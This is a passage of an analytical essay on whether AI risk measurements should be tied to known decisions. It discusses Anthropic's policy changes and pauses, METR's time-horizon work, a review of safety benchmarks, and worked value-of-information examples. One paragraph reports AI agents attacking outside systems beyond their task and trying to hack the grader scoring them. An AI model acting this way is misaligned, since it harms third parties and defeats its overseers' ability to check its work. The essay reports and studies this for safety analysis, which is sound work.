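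Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression it had bound itself, and he takes significant responsibility for the change. But he points out that the policy always allowed revisions, and says that getting companies to pause unilaterally was never a core aim. A promise written years ahead may turn out to be bad and make the right action harder. The policy wasn't easy to rewrite either, as he had been pushing for the change since February 2025. He also thought it better to revise the policy openly than to wait until a pause came due, because waiting would have taught other companies that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient enough.

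Karnofsky adds that he does not believe any leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. This concedes much of the critics' case, because it means that outsiders who relied on the promise to pause were relying on something the company was unlikely to do. The ASL-3 safeguards are a limited defence, since Anthropic says it could introduce them at reasonable cost, and keeping an affordable promise is weak evidence that a company would keep a ruinous one. The record better supports the smaller claim that a published target can get a company to do affordable safety work it might otherwise neglect. In 2024 Karnofsky had warned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and had called for regulation.

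Other companies' promises have similar limits. OpenAI's 2023 framework barred the company from deploying a model whose risk stayed above "medium" after safeguards, and from further developing one whose risk stayed above "high". Google DeepMind's framework left safeguards to be chosen case by case. The AI Downside reports that the frameworks are still voluntary pledges that each company can revise, and that one company has added a clause, much like Karnofsky's escape clause, that lets it lower its requirements if a rival releases first.

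Governments have begun to make the frameworks compulsory. Anthropic cites laws in California and New York and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act, which require leading developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. A framework can be required without fixing the response to a test result, and in February 2026 Karnofsky did not think regulation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions.

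Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he wants the industry to slow down and proposes laws that would limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. The pause shows that a company can hold models back without a fixed rule requiring it to, but it also leaves the company free to decide when to resume releases.

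## The case for measuring before anyone knows the decision

Hubbard's rule, its milder versions and if-then commitments all require someone to know in advance which decision a measurement will inform. David Moore, the 1998 president of the American Statistical Association, gave the opposite advice, "If you don't know what to measure, measure anyway." He thought people would learn what to measure by doing it. Hubbard quotes him, calls this the "Nike method" after the company's slogan, and sees "a few shortcomings" if people take it to extremes. But he prefers it to what many of his clients do, which is to list obstacles to a measurement and never try it.

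Some of Hubbard's own material supports Moore's case by showing how little effort a first measurement can take. Suppose a firm doesn't know how long its staff spend commuting. If it asks five people picked at random, there is a 93.75% chance that the median for the whole staff lies between the shortest and longest answers. The median falls outside that range only if all five people are above it or all five are below it, each of which has a 1 in 32 chance. A firm that can learn this much from five phone calls has little need to decide beforehand what it will do with the answer.

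Data can also help answer questions that come up only after it is collected. The Chicago Virtual Charter School taught mostly online, using software that recorded every session. When its head, Bruce Law, wanted to judge how well his teachers were doing, he worried that he had no data to use. Hubbard helped him randomly sample slices of the recordings, each a minute or two long. Nobody seems to have planned the recordings for this purpose, and a school that kept only the data it had a use for might have deleted them.

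### METR's running measurements

METR produces the best-known AI measurements that aren't tied to one particular decision. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Daniel Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that its basic mission is to "have the world not be taken by surprise" by dangerous AI. She has since described the strategy as continually trying to work out how dangerous current and near-future systems are. One of her reasons is that governments may later become much more willing to act, and good measurements could then help them act sensibly.

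Nobody can yet say which law or agency would use the results of an AI evaluation. An evaluator who waited to find out would start too late, because hard tests take a long time to build and showing a trend requires earlier results. Some of those results could not be collected later, because companies withdraw old models.

METR's *time horizon* is a measurement of this kind. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At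 the start of that year, people were still quoting a doubling time of about seven months. Anyone who had measured once for a single decision and then stopped would now be planning for progress at about half its actual speed.

Many different people use the figure. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who wrote one of METR's tasks, mentions safety researchers planning their next projects, a journalist asking whether AI was a financial bubble, venture capitalists, and campaigners for regulation. METR could not have listed all of these people before it began. The result might not be worth its cost to any one of them, but METR pays that cost only once and they can all use it.

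Reuse works best when readers can combine a result with facts of their own. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, refused 97.8% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5 requests in 10,000 fell into that category. Multiplying this by the 2.2% that the model did not refuse gives roughly one harmful answer per 100,000 requests. A company with a mental-health app could keep the refusal rate and substitute its own frequency of self-harm requests, which is probably much higher.

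METR does not follow Moore's advice literally, though. Barnes told Filan that it works backwards from stories about how AI could cause a catastrophe. It asks what a model would have to do in each story, turns those activities into long, realistic tasks, and then looks for shorter, cheaper tasks that predict success on the long ones. She contrasted this with ordinary benchmarks, which are often built without a particular goal. So METR starts with a fairly definite danger in mind but leaves open who will use the results and how.

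She also explained that METR favours whole tasks over tests of one narrow skill because people are bad at guessing which skill is holding a model back. An exam that predicts how well a person will work as a doctor is much less predictive for a model, which may pass it long before it can do the job.

### Dangers nobody has defined

People cannot attach a decision to a danger they have not thought of. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and sorted them by whether people were aware of the risk being tested and how well they understood it. Most of them, 170 (81%), tested only known risks defined in advance, for example by giving the model a fixed list of prompts designed to make it break its rules. Another 33 searched for new forms of risks that people had anticipated but did not fully understand. Five tested problems that machine-learning researchers know well but seldom treat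 as safety risks, such as poor performance on data unlike the training data. Only two looked for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. Researchers using such methods have found, for instance, that interacting AI agents may follow one another like a herd.

A count of published benchmarks is a poor measure of total effort, because companies also hire people to attack their models in any way they can think of, and much of that work never becomes a benchmark. But only 72 of the 210 benchmarks came with an explicit statement of risks they did not cover, so a reader could easily take a good score to mean that a model is safe in general.

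The review supports open-ended searching more than it supports measuring without a decision. A company can ask its testers to find anything that should stop it releasing a model on Friday. The testers then know which decision their results will inform, even though they don't know what problems they might find. Yu and colleagues also complain that benchmarks are too little help in making decisions, and note that only 36 of them distinguish more severe harms from less severe ones.

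The better evidence for looking without a decision in mind comes from the summer of 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the grader that was scoring their work. A pass/fail record of the task would have missed most of this. Investigators learned about it by examining everything the agents had done, and it became one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down.

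Learning this way harmed the outsiders who were attacked, and searching does not always find much. Before GPT-4 came out, METR forecast how much more the public would get the model to do than METR's testers had. Barnes said the public found less than METR had expected.

### What led to Anthropic's pauses

If important decisions mostly followed from results specified in advance, we would expect to see that in Anthropic's pauses of November 2026. The company paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models and delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November until at least January. It had also restricted its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

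Amodei said Anthropic delayed training because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time, according to the explanation reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He added that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. He did cite a finding for the release pause, writing that Anthropic had examined its misuse classifiers and "found they were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

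Neither explanation includes a preset threshold. The release pause comes closer to the decision-first model, because someone compared the classifiers with a standard and the result held back a product. But the explanation includes no figure for the standard and leaves unclear whether Anthropic set it before or after seeing the result. The training delay seems to have come from a broader judgement about how far AI had advanced. Amodei's other reason for slowing down, in September, was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. He did not present that as the result of a test tied to a pause either.

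METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated a speed-up of about twofold, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Even a range that wide is good evidence that progress has sped up, which may be all that someone deciding whether to slow down needs to know.

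The pauses therefore fit the view that general knowledge builds up and later informs choices nobody had listed. They don't prove it, because Anthropic might have made the same choices without METR's work. One disadvantage of acting without a stated trigger is that outsiders had no published condition to check. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway.

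The delay may also be smaller than it sounds. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of very rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later.

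Amodei wants the law to work more like an if-then commitment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as favouring blocking models that reach "certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block models, but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

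### Doubts about general measurement

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, has said that he does not understand how METR's time-horizon work is supposed to make the world better. Still, he generally expects good to come of helping people understand what is happening, even when he cannot say how. His larger complaint is that too many talented people went into evaluations and conditional commitments when they could have been telling policymakers directly that AI is dangerous and that its development should slow down. Barnes disputes how much talent METR took from other technical safety work, but it is fair to ask of any open-ended programme what else its staff could be doing.

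A more serious objection is that general measurements speed up AI. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* takes its main evidence from a January 2026 article by two partners at Sequoia, a large venture capital firm. They used METR's graph to argue that if there was "one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks. The essay compares the graph to Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that computer chips would keep improving at a steady rate. Moore later called it a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies believed they would fall behind if they went any slower.

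Anthropic evidently takes a version of this worry seriously. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in the October assessment, and said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

I would not put much weight on the Sequoia article alone. It shows that investors cited the graph, but not that they invested more because of it. The essayist also argues that ordinary people learn little from the graph because they can judge AI by using it every day, but investors can do that too. The essayist accepts that governments do seem to learn from the graph, and considers this the best argument on the other side.

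Still, the charge exposes a gap in Hubbard's arithmetic. For one person making one decision, free information never has negative value, because the person can ignore it. Published information also changes what other people do, and if it leads them to build dangerous systems sooner, its total value can be negative. The essayist proposes stating whom an experiment is meant to inform and what they will do with the results, which brings back much of Hubbard's rule that the decision be named before measuring.

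Decision analysts have a different answer to Moore. They can value exploration without knowing the decision, as long as they can estimate the chance that the result will change some later choice. Suppose a study costs $100,000 and has a 5% chance of changing somebody's choice, and the change would be worth $10 million on average. The study is then worth $500,000. If the chance is only 0.5%, the study is worth $50,000, which is less than it costs.

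It is hard to know whether 5% or 0.5% is closer to the truth, but a track record would help. Hubbard's bank managers could name only a few cases in which their weekly reports had affected a decision, and funders of AI evaluations could ask which decisions past evaluations have affected. For unforeseen dangers, even a good track record would be a rough guide, because most searches will find nothing and one may find something that matters more than all the rest.

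### Whether one test can be best for everything

When nobody knows which decision is coming, there is usually no single test that is best for all the possibilities. In the early 1950s the mathematician David Blackwell proved that one test is at least as valuable as another for every possible decision only if the second is a degraded version of the first. This means you could reproduce the second test by altering the first test's results at random, with fixed odds, without looking at the models again.

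In the invented release decision, test A catches 90% of dangerous models and flags 20% of safe ones, while the weaker test catches 50% and also flags 20%. Anyone with A's results could match the weaker test's rates by randomly keeping about 54% of A's flags and randomly adding flags to about 11% of its clean results. So nobody should pay more for the weaker test than for A, whatever their decision.

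Now take a test B that also catches only 50% of dangerous models but flags just 2% of safe ones. Let *p* be the share of A's flags that we keep and *q* the share of A's clean results that we turn into flags. To reproduce B from A, we would need:

- 0.9*p* + 0.1*q* = 0.5 for dangerous models
- 0.2*p* + 0.8*q* = 0.02 for safe models

Reproducing B from A would require *q* to be about −0.12, but a share cannot be negative. Reproducing A from B is also impossible, because it would require keeping about 163% of B's flags. Neither test is a degraded version of the other, so by Blackwell's theorem each is the better choice for some decision.

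A is better for the release decision, but B would be better for an outside institute deciding whether to raise a public alarm about a model. Suppose that staying silent about a dangerous model would cost $300 million and a false alarm would cost $100 million, perhaps because people stop listening. With a 10% chance of danger, silence has an expected cost of $30 million and an alarm $90 million, so the institute stays silent by default. Raising the alarm is better once the chance of danger passes 25%.

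| For 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Safe models flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Chance of danger after a flag | 33% | 74% |
| Chance of danger after a clean result | 1.4% | 5.4% |
| Value for the release decision ($ million) | 9.4 | 0 |
| Value for the alarm decision ($ million) | 9 | 13.2 |

Test B is worth nothing to the company because its clean results are not reassuring enough to justify a release. The institute can act on either test, but A would cause 180 false alarms and B only 18, and that reduction outweighs the harm from the dangerous models that B misses.

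If an evaluator can run only one test and doesn't know which of these decisions will arise, A has the higher expected value when the chance of facing the release decision is above about 31%. If both decisions will arise, and the losses from one don't affect the other, the values for the two decisions add up to 18.4 for A and 13.2 for B.

Adding up values in this way assumes that everyone is neutral about risk. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two departments with the same moderate aversion to risk. One is choosing between nothing and an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. The other is choosing between a sure $1,000 and a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. Perfect information about the gamble can give the first department the larger gain in expected utility, even though the second would pay more for it. Evaluators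 who want to compare users should therefore ask what each would pay for the information.

Nobody has to choose between A and B if they are the same test with different pass marks. Suppose the test gives each model a danger score, and A flags every model with at least a moderate score while B flags only those with a high one. Publishing the score then serves both users, because A and B are less detailed versions of it. Of the 1,000 models, 68 have high scores (50 of them dangerous), 202 have moderate scores (40 dangerous) and 730 have low scores (10 dangerous). The company releases only the models with low scores and gets the full 9.4. The institute raises the alarm only about those with high scores and gets the full 13.2. METR's time horizons have the same advantage over a pass or fail result, because a reader who cares about eight-hour tasks and another who cares about month-long tasks can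 both use a figure in hours.
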